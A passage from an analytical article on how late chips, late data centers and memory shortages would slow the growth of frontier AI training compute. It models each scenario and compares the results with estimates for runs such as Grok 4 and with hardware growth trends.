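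K × ln(1/s) − K × ln(L/L₀) + (L − L₀), where K = 12/ln G

The first term is the loss of speed, the second is the compute gained from a longer run, and the third is the extra time that run takes. At 5x a year, K is 7.5 months, and extending the run beyond that length no longer helps. A result of zero or less means the developer has caught up.

### New chips come a year late

In the first scenario, the new chips are twice as fast as the old ones and arrive 12 months late, but the site is ready. Each new chip draws 1.3 times as much power as an old one, about the ratio between the GB200 and the H100. The site has exactly enough power for the planned number of new chips, and the developer can buy as many old chips as it can run.

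Replacing every new chip with one old chip halves the speed, which puts the run 5.2 months behind the trend. A six-month delay in the new chips would put the run just as far behind, as long as it ended before they arrived.

Because old chips draw less power, the site can hold 1.3 times as many of them. This raises the speed to 65% of the plan and reduces the loss to 3.2 months. Adding chips from experiments raises the speed to 81% and reduces the loss to 1.5 months. These extra chips will probably be of the old generation too, since Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips provide more than half of the total computing power until about four years after their introduction. The developer then trains for 4.5 months instead of three, which removes the remaining loss and puts the model back on trend.

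The weakest assumption is that the old chips can still be bought. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the H100 and H200 accounted for only about 1% of spending on AI chips, based on figures from Epoch AI. If the developer in this scenario could find only half of the old chips it wanted, 4.4 months of the delay would remain uncovered after every other step. If it could find none, the building would stand empty, and a chip delay would set the developer back as much as a site delay.

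### A site comes a year late

In the second scenario, a developer planned to put half of the run's chips in a new data center, which opens 12 months late. All the chips are the same type and have been delivered. Other sites have room for half of the displaced chips, and connecting these sites slows the run by 5%.

As in the earlier example of a late site, using the other buildings raises the speed from 50% to 71% of the plan and cuts the loss from 5.2 to 2.5 months. Moving chips from experiments raises the speed to 89% and cuts the loss to 0.9 months, which the developer can cover by finishing three weeks late. If the developer had to keep to the original date, it could instead rent a cluster with about 12% of the planned number of chips.

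The result is much worse if no other site has room. Reassigning chips from experiments then raises the speed only from 50% to 62.5%, which leaves a loss of 3.5 months. Finishing later can recover at most 2.3 of those months, so 1.2 months remain uncovered.

With three months' notice, a developer could start early on the half of the chips that are already in working buildings and train for six months. It would reach the planned compute by the original date without using any other site. However, the experiments running on those chips would have to stop three months earlier, and the model would have an older design.

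Losing half of a run's chips is a severe case. CoreWeave's delayed site in Denton, which was reportedly meant for OpenAI, had the capacity of about 130,000 H100s in February 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was equal to about 7% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, although the site could have held a larger share of a particular run's chips.

### Memory holds back every developer for a year

In the third scenario, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory stops chip production from growing for a year. Such a shortage would affect all AI chips, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of their component costs. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter stays flat for that year instead of growing by 2.5x, then grows at the old rate again. Each developer keeps its share of the world's chips.

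If chip sales have grown by 2.5x a year for a long time, the chips in use equal 1/ln 2.5, or 1.09, years of sales at the current rate. Another year of normal growth would raise this to 2.73, while a year of flat sales would raise it to 2.09, or 77% of the plan. A training run that starts when the shortage ends is therefore only 2.0 months behind. The loss is small because the old chips keep working and the factories keep delivering.

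But the loss keeps growing after the shortage ends, because sales restart from a lower level and stay at 40% of what they would have been. A year later, the world has 3.73 units of computing power instead of 6.82, and training is 4.5 months behind. Unless manufacturers catch up, the gap eventually reaches a factor of 2.5, or a delay of 6.8 months.

Most margins help little against this kind of delay. Older chips need memory too, and extra sites don't help without chips to put in them. Each developer can still take chips from its own experiments and train for longer. For a run at the end of the shortage, these two measures are enough. The chips from experiments reduce the loss from 2.0 to 0.3 months, and an extra week of training covers the rest.

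For a run one year later, the margins together leave 1.8 months of the loss uncovered. Using chips from experiments reduces the loss from 4.5 to 2.8 months, but the planned run is now 4.2 months long instead of three, and extending it to 7.5 months gains only 1.0 month net.

The largest developers could also outbid other users of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most AI compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. To cover the remaining 1.8 months, they would need to raise their combined share by a factor of 1.3, for example from 40% to 51%.

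However, the largest developers already take a growing share of the world's computing power in normal years. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the world, they would have about 80% within five years. A shortage would use up the remaining share sooner, and developers with less money would have to give up chips.

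### Other growth rates and run lengths

The scenarios change considerably if the planned run is longer. The table shows how many months of delay remain uncovered for planned runs of three and six months, at growth rates of 5x a year and at each end of Epoch's range for the trend. In the last row, the planned runs have lengthened to 4.2 and 8.4 months.

| Delay | 3-month run, 4x a year | 3-month run, 5x | 3-month run, 6x | 6-month run, 4x | 6-month run, 5x | 6-month run, 6x |
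|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Site late, room elsewhere for half of its chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Site late, no room elsewhere | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Memory shortage, run at its end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Memory shortage, run a year later | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The planned length of a training run affects how much delay the margins can absorb more than the growth rate does. A developer whose runs already last six months gains almost nothing by finishing later, so it has to cover nearly the whole delay with chips and buildings.

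With a faster trend, each month of waiting puts developers that extend their runs further behind, but a given loss of compute equals fewer months of growth. For the late site with no room elsewhere, the first effect is stronger with a three-month run and the second is stronger with a six-month run.

The results also depend on taking chips from experiments. If a developer with a three-month run did not do this, 0.9 months of delay would remain uncovered with late chips and growth of 5x a year, and 0.2 months with a late site and room for half of its chips. For the run a year after the memory shortage, 3.5 months would remain uncovered.

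### The largest known runs

These scenarios suggest that one delay alone would rarely push a developer more than a few months off the trend. Estimates of training compute are too imprecise to confirm this, even for the best-known runs. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, while its list of notable models gives 3.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4, which used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 5x a year from there would have reached 4.6 × 10²⁶. Grok 3 was therefore on trend by the higher estimate and two months behind by the lower one.

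Grok 4 followed in July 2025, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still called it the largest known training run. Measured from GPT-4 in the same way, Grok 4 was already more than four months behind the trend at its release. But the comparison is rough, because GPT-4 may itself have been above the trend and its compute is also an estimate.

The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 is also uncertain. Epoch AI bases it mainly on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. It calculates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would require 57% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the usual range for large runs, or 29% in 8-bit. At 40% utilization in 16-bit, the same hours would give only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a difference equal to 2.7 months of growth in training compute.

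The run length is also unclear. EPRI notes that xAI's Colossus data center grew from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs and that nobody outside the company knows how many were available for Grok 4. The 246 million GPU-hours would take 102 days on 100,000 GPUs and 51 days on 200,000.

Both models were probably trained on Hoppers while Blackwell was late. They show that a developer with enough older-generation chips could stay fairly close to the trend. But xAI launched Colossus in the same month that the Blackwell delay became public, so it must have ordered its Hoppers earlier, and not as replacements for late Blackwells.

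### How fast the hardware has grown

Hardware data are more complete than data on training runs, and they indicate what developers could have trained. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, concludes that growth in training compute relied mainly on larger supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance of leading supercomputers has grown 2.5x a year since 2019. It separately estimates that the world's total stock of AI chips has grown faster, by about 3.3x a year since 2022.

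Newer figures show faster growth at the largest sites and slower growth in the world's supply. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in one data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x |
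| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | Since 2019 | 2.5x |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | Since August 2024 | 3.3x |
| Power capacity of the largest data center | Since mid-2024 | 2.3x |
| World stock of AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3x |
| World computing capacity | Latest year, reported in November 2026 | 2.6x |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x |
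| OpenAI's fleet | 2024 and 2025 | About 4x |

The fall from 3.3x to 2.6x doesn't necessarily mean that late chips are slowing the industry, because the longer period includes the 2023 surge in chip sales. Epoch AI sees some evidence that quarterly sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. The slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

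Power figures from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* help separate the effects of chips and buildings. Computing capacity at the largest site grew 1.4 times as fast per year as its power capacity, mostly because chips became more efficient. If buildings and power had arrived on time but chips hadn't improved, the record would have grown by only about 2.3x a year. Each year without better chips would have put the record another 2.7 months behind its trend.

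Since 2024, the largest sites have grown almost fast enough to support the trend in training compute. Their capacity has grown 3.3x a year, so if runs also lengthen by 1.4x a year, training compute can grow 4.6x a year. OpenAI's fleet has grown even faster. If its runs also lengthened by 1.4x a year and used the same share of the fleet, its training compute would grow 5.6x a year.

Developers also had enough hardware for a run much larger than Grok 4. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-size training runs a month. At that rate, it could have matched Grok 4's training compute in about five weeks.

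If Grok 4 was on trend, the largest model of July 2026 should have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. In late March, the Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, had computing capacity equivalent to 690,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, it could have performed 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, which would have put the model about a month behind the trend. But the whole site would have had to train a single model while Anthropic couldn't meet its customers' demand.

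### Why the trend in 2026 remains uncertain

We don't know whether any developer made such a run. Epoch AI notes in its comparison of OpenAI's fleet with the training trend that it has only limited data on closed models released after early 2025. The 5x rate is an average since 2020, so it still depends mostly on older models and might not reflect a slowdown in 2026 at all.

Grok 4's position at the top of the list is weak evidence of a slowdown. If no developer had trained a larger model by September 2026, the largest training run would not have grown for 14 months, while the trend would have brought it to 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But xAI has been more open about its training clusters than most of its competitors, and the list would not include a larger run by a company that publishes neither its chip count nor its run length.

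The answer to a public forecasting question also depends on what companies disclose. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Training compute growing 5x a year from Grok 4 would have passed that mark around December 2025, but a developer could have trained such a model without telling anyone.

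Estimating compute from benchmark scores doesn't solve this. When Epoch AI tested its method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 5.9 months of trend growth. The method also overestimates the compute of newer models, because better algorithms let them reach the same scores with less. Epoch didn't use it for reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when answering questions, as most leading models now do.

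Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute show how large the errors can be. Its benchmark scores suggest 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch's assumptions about its hardware and run length give between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization. The hardware estimate is two to nine times higher, and that gap could hide a year's delay.

A new training method can make capability scores rise faster without faster growth in training compute, so rising scores aren't conclusive evidence of compute growth either. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run.

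The index could also keep rising if training compute grew more slowly. If algorithms improve by 3x a year and training compute grows by 5x, effective compute grows by 15x. If late hardware cut the growth of training compute to 2.5x, effective compute would still grow by 7.5x a year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, a score compatible with either a run several times larger than Grok 4's or a smaller run that used better methods and more post-training.
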